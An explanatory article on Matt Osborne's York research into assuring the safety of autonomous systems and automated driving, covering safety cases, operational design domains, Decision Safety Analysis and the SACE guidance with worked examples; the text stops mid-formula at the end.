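# Matt Osborne's work on the safety assurance of automated driving systems

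## Who is Matt Osborne, and what does it mean to assure a self-driving vehicle?

Matt Osborne is a safety engineer and researcher associated with the University of York in England. He studies how engineers can show that software and autonomous systems are safe. An autonomous system can make decisions independently of human control. Osborne's methods are meant for all such systems, including self-driving vehicles.

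Assuring a self-driving vehicle means giving people good reason, before it goes into service, to believe it is safe enough for its intended use. This is a separate job from building it well, because a company can build something safe and still be unable to show that it is. An engineer Osborne interviewed about military aircraft software described roughly this situation.

Osborne came to the subject partly through consultancy. In his doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, Osborne (2024) recalls clients who were sure they knew where their safety problems lay but often pointed to symptoms rather than causes. The thesis is dated November 2024, while York's record (2025) dates the doctorate to 2025 and lists Richard Hawkins and Mark Nicholson as supervisors. By then Osborne was already publishing from York. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) gave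 their affiliation in *Understanding safety engineering practice* as the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a York research programme that the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) has since succeeded.

Osborne has also been linked to a CfAA fellowship, but the evidence for this is thinner. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers four fellowships a year to people who work on autonomous systems for non-academic employers, such as regulators or manufacturers, and who want to spend time with its researchers. Its page on the scheme does not list any holders. York also has staff with titles like "Research Fellow", so the word "fellow" alone does not show which kind of post someone held.

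### A safety case in miniature

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Cruise control is not an ADS, because a person still steers and watches the road. Suppose an ADS drives a small shuttle bus around a campus at 20 km/h, on a route that passes a pedestrian crossing.

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. One hazard here is that the shuttle approaches an occupied crossing too fast to stop, even if nobody is hurt. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do about the hazard. For example, when a person on the crossing comes within 15 metres, the ADS shall start braking within half a second.

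At 20 km/h the shuttle travels about 2.8 metres in the half second. If the brakes then slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it needs another 5.1 metres to stop, or about 8 metres in all. That seems to leave plenty of room.

Engineers would test that margin with a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a structured search for deviations from intended behaviour. They apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "late" or "other than", to each intended action, then ask what would cause the deviation and what would follow. If the shuttle responds one second late, it travels an extra 5.6 metres but still stops in under 14. On a wet road, where the brakes might be only half as effective, the same delay increases the stopping distance to nearly 19 metres, and the shuttle runs through the crossing. The half-second limit therefore matters much more than it first appeared to, and the engineers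 now know that they need evidence from wet roads.

The safety case puts this together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. For the shuttle it might run:

- Claim: on this route, the shuttle will stop short of anyone on the crossing.
- Argument: it detects people at 15 metres or more and brakes within half a second; it then needs about 8 metres to stop on a dry road and 13 on a wet one.
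- Evidence: logs of detection distances by day and night, braking tests on both surfaces, and measurements of the delay, including runs with a faulty sensor.

Each part can fail separately. The logs might come only from summer. Or the evidence might be sound but the argument might leave out a case, as this one does. A child could run out from behind a parked van six metres ahead. The shuttle cannot stop in six metres from 20 km/h, however well its sensors work. It could from 16 km/h on a dry road, but the requirements don't include slowing down for parked vans.

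### What goes when the driver goes

A human driver who saw the van would probably have slowed down without any engineer having written a requirement to do so. Conventional car safety relies heavily on this kind of judgement. According to a June 2020 post on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's blog, the driver's part in controlling the vehicle is fundamental to the automotive industry's model of functional safety risk. Under ISO 26262, the industry's main functional safety standard, engineers rate a hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how readily the driver or others could avoid the harm, so a fault that most drivers could handle gets a milder rating.

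Removing the driver largely removes that allowance. It also removes someone who can deal with a mattress on the carriageway, follow a police officer's signal to go through a red light, and notice when fog has made the posted speed unsafe. Nobody had to specify these responses because the driver supplied them. The developers of an ADS have to foresee such situations, or at least give the system a safe way to respond to those they failed to foresee. They also have to decide where and when it may drive, whereas drivers can decide for themselves to stay at home in the snow.

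### How safety engineers work, and how they are supposed to

All of this depends on the engineers who find the hazards and write the requirements. Osborne's doctoral research is about how people do this safety work, not about vehicles. Its main case is software for military aircraft.

The research starts from the complaint that companies, standards committees and researchers have spent decades changing the way safety engineers work, yet the same problems seem to persist. Osborne and colleagues suggest that the reformers looked at only part of the work. Their example is the checklist, which helps when staff skip steps in a sound procedure but doesn't fix a procedure that is wrong. They also criticize new analysis methods whose inventors judge them only by whether they would have prevented some famous accident.

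This is plausible, though the evidence for it is slight. Osborne and colleagues write that past fixes "seem to have been largely ineffective" and call the evidence of continuing problems anecdotal. Osborne searched the literature for empirical studies of whether software safety practice is effective and found none. If no such studies exist, nobody has shown whether the fixes worked or failed.

Their remedy is to describe the work before trying to change it. Practice "as desired" is what would achieve the organisation's safety objectives. Practice "as required" is what engineers must do according to the documents, and it comes in two forms: published standards, which they call open, and a company's internal procedures, which they call closed. Practice "as observed" is what engineers actually do. The process has ten steps, because there are four things to model and six pairs to compare.

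Comparing observed practice directly with desired practice is clever because it measures engineers' work against the original objective. An ordinary audit checks whether they follow the procedure, so it records a fault even if they have quietly departed from a poor procedure to do something better. The direct comparison gives the analyst a chance to notice the improvement.

The 2024 paper by Osborne and colleagues covers only a small part of this and includes no observation of engineers. They assessed ARP 4754A, a set of guidelines for developing civil aircraft systems that a supplier of military aircraft software had chosen as its open standard. They derived seven criteria from the first of the "4+1" principles of software safety, under which safety requirements must address the ways software could contribute to a system's hazards. They judged that the standard fully met one criterion, the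 description of the operating environment. They found eight documents that together might define the software in the system, but the standard included no activity that would produce the two most obvious candidates. It also didn't call for a hazard log, the running record of known hazards that most safety engineers would expect.

A standard can reasonably leave such things to the companies that use it, so Osborne's thesis also examined whether one company, an anonymous maker of military avionics, filled the gaps. The company supplied eight process documents, which referred to 103 more. He drew the activities in them as a network, using an adapted form of a notation called FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), and recorded each activity's inputs, outputs and timing, and the people and methods it needed. He then interviewed two employees: a product safety engineer who had become the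 project's internal safety assessor, and a software team lead with more than 30 years on the company's projects.

The gaps mostly stayed open. The documents often told engineers what to do without telling them how or when. Nothing in them required safety requirements to be unambiguous or verifiable. The interviews added some striking details:

- The company divided its numerical safety targets equally among ten systems, without regard to how much each contributed to a hazard.
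- Engineers recorded their assumptions formally, but the safety engineer said that these were "managed elsewhere", and Osborne could not establish where or by whom.
- After a mid-life upgrade the team changed how it derived software safety requirements and left the process documents as they were.
- System requirements often reached the software team too late for it to make meaningful changes.

One finding concerned SHARD, a variant of the HAZOP described above that is adapted to computer systems. The company claimed in its processes to use SHARD, but the safety engineer said the team had in fact done a HAZOP and had not considered how the software itself could fail. The software lead remembered a SHARD analysis, but one that treated the software as a single block and looked only at failures outside it, such as a lost signal. Although the two accounts do not quite match, both describe a less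 thorough analysis than the paperwork implied.

The software lead said that a review had found "nothing wrong" with the existing software, and credited this to good engineers whose work nobody had formally recorded. By this account, reworking the safety requirements let the customer see how safe the product was but did not make it safer. Osborne saw the reliance on people as a risk, since their knowledge leaves when they do. Experienced people were making up for what the written process left out, which resembles the driver's role, although Osborne does not make that comparison.

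Osborne is careful about these findings. Two interviews are not the same as watching engineers at work, and he says that "as disclosed" would be a more accurate label than "as observed". The recording software failed to transcribe one interview properly, and he checked the company against only the first of the principles. Most importantly, he calls what he found potential impediments, because confirming them would have taken further work with the company, which was outside the scope of the doctorate. Nobody tried a remedy. The thesis shows that the method can find discrepancies worth investigating, but leaves open whether acting on them would make anything safer, which was his original complaint about other people's fixes.

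He is less cautious about the method itself. Three anonymous experts tried parts of it and scored it. Two somewhat agreed that it covers every element of software safety practice and one somewhat disagreed, but Osborne read the dissent as a comment on existing standards and concluded that the method was complete. One expert objected that a traffic-light rating was too crude for comparing documents written for different purposes. That objection seems right, and Osborne partly conceded it by recommending extra steps for standards that set goals instead of activities. His claim that the method suits any industry rests on the experts' opinions and on studies still to be done.

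Osborne did attempt a case study in the car industry, using three process documents from a designer of electric drive technology. He began to model them, but dropped the case without assessing it after his requests for more went unanswered and his contact left the firm. The documents covered requirements management for electric drives, so even a finished study would have had little to do with automated driving.

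### The published record

In December 2025, White Rose Research Online, the repository that York shares with Leeds and Sheffield, listed seven works by Osborne, not counting the thesis (*Items where authors include "Osborne, Matthew"*, 2025). Osborne is first author of four: the *Safety Science* paper, a 2022 conference paper with Hawkins and John McDermid on the safety of decisions that autonomous systems make, a 2024 paper with Hawkins on defining the context in which such systems can operate safely, and an unpublished discussion paper with Nicholson, *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*. In the thesis, Osborne dates the skills paper to 2023 and lists it among the sources of the thesis's material. Skills are also an unresolved problem in the thesis, because its method depends heavily on an expert analyst. Osborne's first recommendation is to work out what that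 analyst needs to know.

He is a co-author of the other three works. McDermid leads a ten-author article on a systematic approach to the safety of autonomy. Victoria Hodge leads a paper on drones that inspect mines, and Phillip Mulvana leads one on robots in the nuclear industry, which reviews the experience of applying York's safety guidance for autonomous systems. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC* also includes a 2021 paper by Osborne, Nicholson and Hawkins on an "as desired" model of software safety assurance, an early part of the doctoral work.

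None of these titles mentions driving. Automotive is one of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's priority domains, and its blog has posts on automated driving, but their named authors are other people, including Simon Burton and BMW's Vladislav Nenchev. Osborne's contribution to the subject has to come mainly from the two papers on autonomous systems in general, one on context and one on decisions.

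## How should the conditions in which a vehicle may drive be defined?

The safety argument for the campus shuttle held for one route and one speed. For road vehicles, engineers usually record limits like these as an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering body, defines a vehicle's ODD in J3016, its standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the automation. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic that must be present or absent. One car's ODD might include motorways in daylight and light rain but exclude snow.

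Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that SAE never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is in its definition of the operational design domain (ODD). Osborne and Hawkins (2024), in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collect six definitions of the ODD. Two of them, including SAE's, refer to the conditions the system was designed for. The other four define the ODD as everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, a subset of the situations a human driver could deal with, an abstraction of the context in which the system operates, or the domain in which the vehicle can operate safely.

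Suppose a company designs a car to drive in fog, but the car fails to detect pedestrians in it. Fog is inside the ODD if the term means the conditions the company designed for, but outside if it means the conditions in which the car can operate safely. Two engineers could therefore accept the same document and disagree about whether the car may drive in fog.

Osborne and Hawkins doubt that anyone can rely on ODDs to show safety while such differences remain. They cite *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) as finding no common definition, but the interviews in that study suggest less disagreement. Heyn and colleagues spoke to 13 people, mostly at car makers and their suppliers. All 13 accepted SAE's definition, although the interviewers had shown it to them beforehand. The interviewees lacked a standard format for ODDs, and they worked in different orders. One derived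 the ODD from the use cases, while another did the reverse. The confusion may be more about what to write down than about what the term means.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in an ODD. Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, allows it to limit the vehicle's behaviour and state as well as its environment. Osborne and Hawkins think limits on behaviour and state belong in the safety requirements. On their view, an ODD can include rain, but "drive no faster than 60 km/h in rain" is a safety requirement because it tells the ADS what to do. Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the ODD to confine the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne's paper argues instead that the analysis must always be complete, and that the model of the surroundings need only be as detailed as the analysis requires.

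Khastgir's view is the closest to Osborne and Hawkins's. He defines the ODD as the operating environment that a system's designers intended and in which it can operate safely. Khastgir and colleagues also proposed "informed safety", which means that drivers should know an automated system's limits so that they trust it neither too much nor too little. Osborne and Hawkins accept Khastgir's definition of the ODD but decide that the term is too muddled to keep, so they introduce their own, the Operational Domain Model (ODM).

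Adding a term is a strange way to help a field that already has too many, and Shakeri blames this habit for some of the confusion. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give a better reason in *The Safety of Autonomy*, an article Osborne co-wrote. They call the ODM "analogous" to the ODD and say they chose another name because their approach also covers systems that aren't vehicles.

### Three parts of one context

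The more important change is that the ODM doesn't stand alone. It belongs to the context of safe operation (CSO), which is everything that engineers must define before they can argue that a system is safe. The CSO has three parts:

- The ODM describes the surroundings with which the system must interact safely. It also records when and for how long the system may operate, and any places it must keep out of.
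- The autonomous capabilities are what the system can do without a person. SAE's levels are too coarse for this, so the engineers describe how the system senses, understands, decides and acts, and add its known weaknesses, such as a cheap camera that works badly in poor light.
- The operating scenarios are the sequences of actions and events that the system may go through while it does its job.

Osborne and Hawkins illustrate the connection with an autonomous shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks. Its front-mounted LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, fails. The capabilities might show that a camera can take over, and the ODM shows whether people walk on the route and whether heavy rain could spoil the camera's view as well. To judge how dangerous the fault is, the analyst also needs to know what the shuttle is doing. The fault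 may not matter for the moment if the shuttle is parked at the terminal, but it may matter a great deal if the shuttle is approaching a pedestrian crossing.

A change to one part can also affect the others. If the airport closed the route to pedestrians, some of the crossing scenarios would disappear, and simpler sensors might be enough for the shuttle.

Scenarios quickly become unwieldy. For an office robot following a planned path, Osborne and Hawkins list twelve complications, including a blind corner, a flat battery and a door in the way. If each could be present or absent independently, there would be 4,096 combinations. Osborne and Hawkins recommend activity diagrams, a kind of flow chart, to keep track of them.

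### Adding detail only when something calls for it

Osborne and Hawkins reject a model that lists every object the system could ever meet and all of each object's features, because most of that detail may have no bearing on safety. For a person, the features might include height, build, age and whether they are wearing a hat. For a door, they might include colour, texture and degree of transparency. This detail can also do harm. Each entry tends to become a requirement for the system to recognise that thing, so the developers may buy sensors they don't need or fit the recognition software too closely to its training examples.

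Osborne and his colleagues prefer to start with a few broad categories. For a robot in an office, these are moving objects, either living or mechanical, and static objects such as furniture and walls. At first the robot only has to detect objects and keep its distance. Whether it must also tell a person from a trolley can be decided later. It can help to wait before adding details such as rainfall to the model, because the danger could come from water on the ground, which might equally be a spillage, or from moisture on a lens. Which of these matters depends on the tyres and the camera, which nobody has chosen at that stage.

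The detail arrives through a repeated cycle, which Osborne and Hawkins draw as a spiral, inspired by one that Boehm published for software development in 1988. Each turn passes through four quadrants:

1. The designers make decisions, such as which sensors to use.
2. The engineers update the CSO to match, checking each part against the others.
3. They analyse the updated CSO for ways in which the system could cause harm.
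4. They write or revise the safety requirements, and define the restricted conditions in which the system may carry on after something has changed for the worse.

The results lead to new design decisions, and the next turn begins.

This should keep the model small, but analysts can only ask for more detail about something that has occurred to them. York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which Osborne co-wrote, has good examples of broad categories that hide a danger. A model that lists "people" can miss the differences between adults and children, which matter to a shuttle in a pedestrian area. One that lists "walls" can miss the translucent ones, which LiDAR may not detect. An analyst who knows how LiDAR works will ask about the walls, but anyone else would have no reason to. A complete analysis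 of a deliberately sparse model therefore needs a very good analyst, as does the method in Osborne's thesis.

### The office robot

The York team tried the process on robots that would deliver small packages around an office. In the starting concept, anyone in the building could call a robot and send it somewhere with a package.

The first CSO had little detail. The robot would sense, understand, decide and act, but nobody had decided how. It would work for part of a normal working day and stay out of stairways and toilets. The building had rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, and the rooms had walls, floors and doors. The team analysed this with Decision Safety Analysis, Osborne's method for finding how an autonomous system's decisions could cause harm, and then with a HAZOP. These analyses produced requirements to keep a safe distance, detect moving objects within a set range, and detect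 certain static objects that might cause problems for the sensors.

In the second iteration, the team chose the sensors and detection software, and only then used the building's detailed design to fill in the angle, brightness and temperature of the light. It also added three awkward objects: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In a laboratory, the team tested whether the sensors could detect these objects as the light varied, down to complete darkness.

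No single sensor detected all three objects in every light. Without lighting, the robot needed both its LiDAR and its "point cloud", a set of points in space that marks out nearby surfaces. These became its minimum equipment list for detecting static objects in the dark, and so a safety requirement. Because the robot needed both, the designers also had to find a way to detect when either had failed, which started a third turn of the spiral.

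This is the best evidence for the method, because an early analysis led to specific tests, which changed the design. The evidence is still thin. Osborne and Hawkins summarise the results in one sentence and do not say how many trials they ran, how often each sensor missed or what device produced the point cloud, so another team could not repeat the tests from this account. The results also do not show that a simpler process would have missed the same problem.

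### Eleven lux

A robot that has lost a sensor may not need to stop at once. Colwell and colleagues proposed a restricted operational domain for automated vehicles, a set of conditions in which a vehicle with a fault can still drive safely with reduced functions. Osborne and Hawkins extend this to changes in the surroundings, alone or combined with faults, and call the result a Reduced Operational Domain Model (RODM). A system in an RODM has left its ODM but can keep working under limits, such as a lower speed. There seems to be demand for this in the car industry, since most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted a description of conditions beyond the ODD in which a system performs worse but remains safe.

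The worked example concerns light, measured in lux. In Osborne and Hawkins's diagram, a level of 11 lux or less triggers an RODM, and the robot has to moderate its speed or direction. If the lighting has failed and the infrared camera then fails too, the robot is effectively blind. That may be unsafe, depending on what the robot is doing, and it must immediately move to where it presents the least risk, such as the least obstructed place.

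To tell these states apart, the robot has to monitor the light level, the health of the infrared camera and the lamps that light the area ahead. It must also check that its own response has worked, for example that it has slowed down after an order to do so. The account doesn't cover the infrared camera failing in good light. The robot can carry on in that case, but it would be unable to see if the lights were switched off, which looks like a good reason to enter an RODM early.

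With a single threshold, the robot would keep speeding up and slowing down when the light hovers around it, as when passing clouds produce readings of 12, 10, 12 and 10 lux. The remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for leaving a state stricter than the condition for entering it. For example, the robot might slow down at 11 lux but return to normal speed only after ten seconds above 15 lux. Hawkins and colleagues call the problem "flip-flopping" and suggest that the system should err towards recognising the boundary early. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes drive slowly in adequate light.

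The example doesn't quite fit the robot. It lists "streetlights" among the things to monitor and considers clouds, which seem irrelevant in a corridor, so Osborne and Hawkins may have adapted it from an outdoor vehicle. It is also unclear why losing the infrared camera would blind a robot that still has a working LiDAR.

They also don't explain where 11 lux comes from. It is very close to one foot-candle, an older unit of illumination equal to about 10.8 lux, which others use as a conventional boundary. For example, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, put the top of their "twilight" band there. If the number is a convention and did not come from the sensor tests, the 11 lux example shows how to use a threshold but not how to find a safe one.

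### Tools, standard lists and recorded data

Osborne and Hawkins have applied the approach to only one system and want further iterations before they trust it over a system's whole life. They build the models by hand. The approach also depends on links with the rest of safety engineering practice, which they say do not exist yet.

They hope modelling software will help with the manual work. It might, but *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) reports that drawing the diagrams can still be tedious, especially for specialists with little training in such tools, and that nobody can capture every relevant scenario at design time. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues instead try writing the ODD in a formal language that a computer can read.

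Making these definitions comparable is harder. If each team adds only the detail its own hazards require, two teams may describe the same road quite differently, and a regulator will struggle to compare their vehicles. Standard taxonomies, such as Britain's PAS 1883, are useful for this reason. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, specifies a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for using them to define an ODD. According to prostep's *Fact Sheet*, users and regulators can then refer to a minimum set of attributes when they procure systems. Shared terms should also make it easier to test two vehicles under the same conditions.

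Shakeri objects that these documents classify the operational domain, meaning the world that vehicles in general may meet, and that an ODD is only the part of it for which engineers built one particular system. His own example has three attributes: road type, whether pedestrians are present, and speed. The operational domain contains every combination of their values. The ODD is the subset that satisfies

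road type = motorway, pedestrians = false, speed < 60 km/h.

Even this short translation contains a small mistake. The version in words allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, which includes exactly 60, but the formula excludes it. Such mistakes are at least easier to spot in a formula.

Osborne and Hawkins cite neither PAS 1883 nor ISO 34503, but the two approaches fit together well. A team could go through the standard list, ask whether each entry might affect safety, and then use the analysis to decide how much detail to add. The list would help an analyst who had forgotten, say, low sun, which Hawkins says in *Defining the operating environment* may make a vehicle's cameras work poorly. It would not help with monitoring ODD attributes, which is the subject of the 11 lux example and is outside the scope of the ISO standard.

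Other researchers get the limits from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance come close to trying York's idea on a car. For a self-parking system, they started from hazards such as hitting a hidden pedestrian and traced the causes back to measurable conditions like fog and light. A program then refined the limits using simulated drives. Some of the learned rules look wrong. For a fast car in heavy rain, they put fog values below about 2,600 inside the ODD and higher values outside it. If the value is visibility in metres, as it is in their list of attributes, the rules allow the car to drive in thick fog but not in clear air.

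Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the whole ODD from recorded conditions. Each record gives a new condition a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more alike the two are. The method combines the scores as

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

so two records that score 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8 together. A new condition is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold.

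They tested this on aircraft collision avoidance, where they already knew the correct ODD. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the threshold they had calibrated, it found only 59% of the conditions that belonged in the vertical system's ODD and 46% for the horizontal system, because the records did not cover large parts of either. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the result reflects where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. If a fleet regularly drove past parked vans too fast to stop for a child, that speed would be included in its ODD. They offer the method to support expert judgement.

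### On a public road

Unlike an office, where someone is in charge of the lamps, furniture and doors, a public road has nobody in charge of everything that affects a vehicle. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that writes guidance for the vehicle industry, includes road maintenance, traffic lights, weather information and school crossing patrols in the wider service on which a vehicle relies. No single organisation is responsible for making sure that these work together, so each organisation involved makes assumptions about the others. A manufacturer might assume that the highway authority keeps lane markings visible, while the authority assumes that vehicles can cope with worn ones.

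A vehicle may also be used somewhere different from the place its designers imagined. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA therefore wants developers to define a "target operating domain" as well as an ODD. Its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) defines the ODD as the conditions the vehicle is designed for, and the target operating domain as the conditions where it is actually deployed. For the airport shuttle, the target operating domain would describe that particular airport, including its roadworks.

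Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an urban street. The complete analysis that Osborne and Hawkins ask for is therefore impossible there, and the safety case has to argue that the engineers missed little. One way to check is to compare the scenarios with data from vehicles already in service, although this can only reveal missing scenarios that those vehicles have encountered.

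Leaving the ODM is also more dangerous on a road. The guidance gives two examples, a flash flood and an accident that diverts a motorway-only car on to a minor road. A slow robot can usually stop in a corridor, but a car in moving traffic may not be able to stop safely, and handing over to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily again. At 70 mph, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time.

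Osborne and Hawkins advise engineers to monitor the direct cause of danger, such as a covered sensor or a loss of grip, rather than the rain that led to it. This is sensible because a road stays slippery after the rain stops. But a car that measures grip through its own tyres may not detect a wet patch until it is driving on it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its windscreen-wiper sensor to judge when rain is too heavy, with a threshold set below the permitted maximum. This gives an earlier warning of a downpour but can't detect standing water when it isn't raining.

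Limits that a vehicle can measure precisely may still be set wrongly. To show how conditions combine, Hawkins and colleagues imagine a vehicle that can drive through fog only in daytime, with visibility of at least 10 metres and at less than 60 mph. Just below that speed, it covers 10 metres in under four-tenths of a second. Unless its sensors reach much further than human eyes, it could stay within all three limits and still hit a stationary lorry before braking had slowed it much.

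## How can a vehicle's own decisions be shown to be safe?

A vehicle that stays within well-chosen limits still has to decide what to do next. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing its surroundings, understanding them, deciding and acting. In a conventional system, a person does the understanding and deciding, or software follows rules that a person wrote. Safety engineers could therefore treat bad decisions mainly as a human problem and deal with them through training, procedures and supervision.

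An autonomous system has no operator to train or supervise, so it can create hazards that a person would avoid. An office robot, unlike a worker with a trolley, may not account for blind corners or wet floors. Familiar hazards also have new causes, such as a robot failing to detect a transparent door.

Researchers have many methods for analysing human error, but Osborne and colleagues think it unclear whether these would work on machines. They argue this only briefly, but one possible reason is that the methods look for human problems such as fatigue or distraction. An analyst would find neither in a robot, and would have no reason to ask whether it can recognise a corner. Osborne and colleagues also found that research on machine decisions tends to assume that safe behaviour is already known. Their method, Decision Safety Analysis (DSA), is meant to help find out what it is.

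### One blind corner

DSA starts with an activity diagram of a task. The analyst marks "understanding points", where the system needs information about its surroundings ("Is there an object in my path?"), and "decision points", where it has to choose ("What should I do about it?").

The York team applied this to its office delivery robots. One task was travelling to a destination, and one complication was a blind corner, meaning any corner the robot can't see around. A wall can create one permanently, or someone can create one for an afternoon by leaving a bag against a desk. The analysis then has five steps:

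1. Identify the features of the surroundings that bear on the decision. Here they are a blind corner and a stationary object in the robot's path.
2. Find the decision and list the options. The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait.
3. Combine each option with what is really there and what the robot believes is there.
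4. Work out what would happen in each case, and write down the hazardous ones in a fixed form: the task, the relevant surroundings and the decision.
5. Find ways to prevent the hazardous outcomes or make them less severe.

Steps 3 and 4 produce a table of outcomes, rearranged here. Osborne and colleagues published 14 of the 16 combinations.

| Real situation and robot's belief | Current speed | Reduced speed | Another route | Stop and wait |
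| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner there, robot knows | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Corner there, robot doesn't know | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but from a mistaken belief | Safe but inefficient |
| No corner, robot believes there is one | Safe, but reveals a planning bug | Safe, but reveals a planning bug | Safe, but reveals a planning bug | Possibly unsafe because of the sudden stop |
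| No corner, robot knows | Correct | Safe, but reveals a planning bug | Not published | Not published |

One hazardous scenario is that the robot, on the way to its destination, approaches a blind corner with an object in its path and continues at its current speed. In step 5, the analysts trace this back to the understanding points that could have led to the wrong choice, such as whether there is a blind corner on the route. They then carry out a HAZOP on only those points.

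Six safety requirements came from the table. The robot must take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audible and visible warnings. It must also identify blind corners on its path, and must not detect corners that aren't there. Finally, the building's management system must make robots slow down near known blind corners. This last requirement is especially useful because it still works when the robot makes a mistake. It doesn't cover the bag by the desk, so the robot also needs a way to detect when it can't see as far as usual, perhaps with a depth camera.

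Some of the requirements need more work. The table assigns the warnings to a case in which the robot doesn't know about the corner and so would have no reason to warn anyone. It rates continuing at reduced speed as hazardous, yet one remedy is to reduce speed, and the analysis doesn't show that 0.25 metres per second is slow enough. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that setting such limits is difficult and leave it for later. The requirements also ban all false detections, which no real sensor could achieve.

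The table also uses a single true-or-false value for both the corner and the object. If the robot could be right or wrong about each separately, there would be 64 combinations, and each further yes-or-no feature would multiply that number by four.

The team derived 32 safety requirements for the robot system, three of them for the building. It then checked the result with a full HAZOP on every point in the diagrams, which took 834 lines and found no further requirements for the robots. That is good evidence that DSA saves work, although Osborne and colleagues don't report how many hours either analysis took. It is weaker evidence that DSA finds everything, because both analyses used the same diagrams and would probably both miss a hazard that nobody had drawn, such as the wet floor.

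### Turning right across traffic

Osborne and colleagues outline one driving decision, a shuttle entering a roundabout. They point out that even stopping can be dangerous, because the vehicle behind may hit a shuttle that brakes unexpectedly. The following example of a turn across oncoming traffic, including its numbers, is only an illustration and doesn't come from them.

Suppose a car with an ADS is waiting in Britain to turn right into a side road and needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane. The relevant surroundings include oncoming vehicles and their speeds, pedestrians crossing the side road, and anything that blocks the view. The car has to decide whether to start the turn. It could go, edge forward for a better view, keep waiting, or give up and drive straight on.

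The worst combination is when an oncoming car will arrive within five seconds, but the ADS believes the road is clear and turns. If the ADS wrongly believes a car is coming and keeps waiting, it mostly causes a delay. But if it starts the turn, wrongly detects a car and stops, it may be stuck across the oncoming lane. Analysing this case requires a second decision point halfway through the turn, with options that depend on the first decision. In 2022, Osborne and colleagues had not yet extended DSA to consecutive decisions, which are hard to avoid in driving.

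A first requirement might be that the ADS shall start the turn only if it will clear the lane at least two seconds before any oncoming vehicle arrives. The car then needs a seven-second gap, which is about 94 metres if the oncoming car is doing 30 mph. An analyst carrying out a HAZOP on the understanding point could ask what happens if the ADS uses a believable but wrong speed. If the other driver is doing 40 mph, a 94-metre gap lasts less than 5.3 seconds, which removes nearly all of the two-second margin. The ADS therefore has to measure speed instead of assuming it, and detect vehicles about 125 metres away to allow for drivers at 40 mph. Another prompt, "less", meaning the system detects fewer objects than are present, might lead the analyst to consider a motorcycle hidden behind a van.

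### From decisions to a safety case

Decision analysis is one part of SACE, York's safety guidance for autonomous systems. Hawkins wrote the current version, 1.1, with Osborne, McDermid, Nicholson, Ibrahim Habli, Mike Parsons and Rob Alexander. It dates from July 2026, supplements an ordinary safety process and has eight stages, which the engineers repeat as the design changes:

1. **Operating context.** The engineers show that they have defined the conditions, capabilities and scenarios well enough to support safe operation.
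2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They show that they have found the situations in which a decision could lead to harm. This is where the table of real situations and beliefs comes in.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They specify how the system must behave, and show that this deals adequately with every hazardous scenario.
4. **Safety requirements.** They translate that behaviour into requirements for each level of the design without losing the original intent.
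5. **Design.** They show that the design can meet those requirements and that they have checked it for dangerous errors.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for new dangers that the design itself has introduced, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle, and deal with them.
7. **Operation out of context.** They show that the system can tell when it is leaving its intended conditions, and that it stays safe during and after the change.
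8. **Verification.** They produce evidence that the system meets its requirements, through testing, mathematical proof or both.

The second stage is stricter about stopping than the 2022 paper. When a robot correctly detects an object in its path and stops, Hawkins and colleagues record a possible obstruction hazard, whereas the 2022 paper's blind-corner table treated stopping as merely inefficient. The stricter approach is better for roads, where a stationary car can block an ambulance.

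In its third stage, SACE defines safe behaviour in a safe operating concept. The concept defines "sufficiently safe", sets requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, specifies reduced operating domains for use after a fault or other change. The requirements describe what someone outside the vehicle could observe. For example, an automated car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to have time to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Requirements for the brakes come later, when there is a braking system to apply them to.

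That example still needs a number. If both cars are travelling at speed v, the one behind takes t seconds to react, and the cars can brake at rates b₁ (behind) and b₂ (in front), a simple estimate of the minimum gap is

vt + v²/2b₁ − v²/2b₂.

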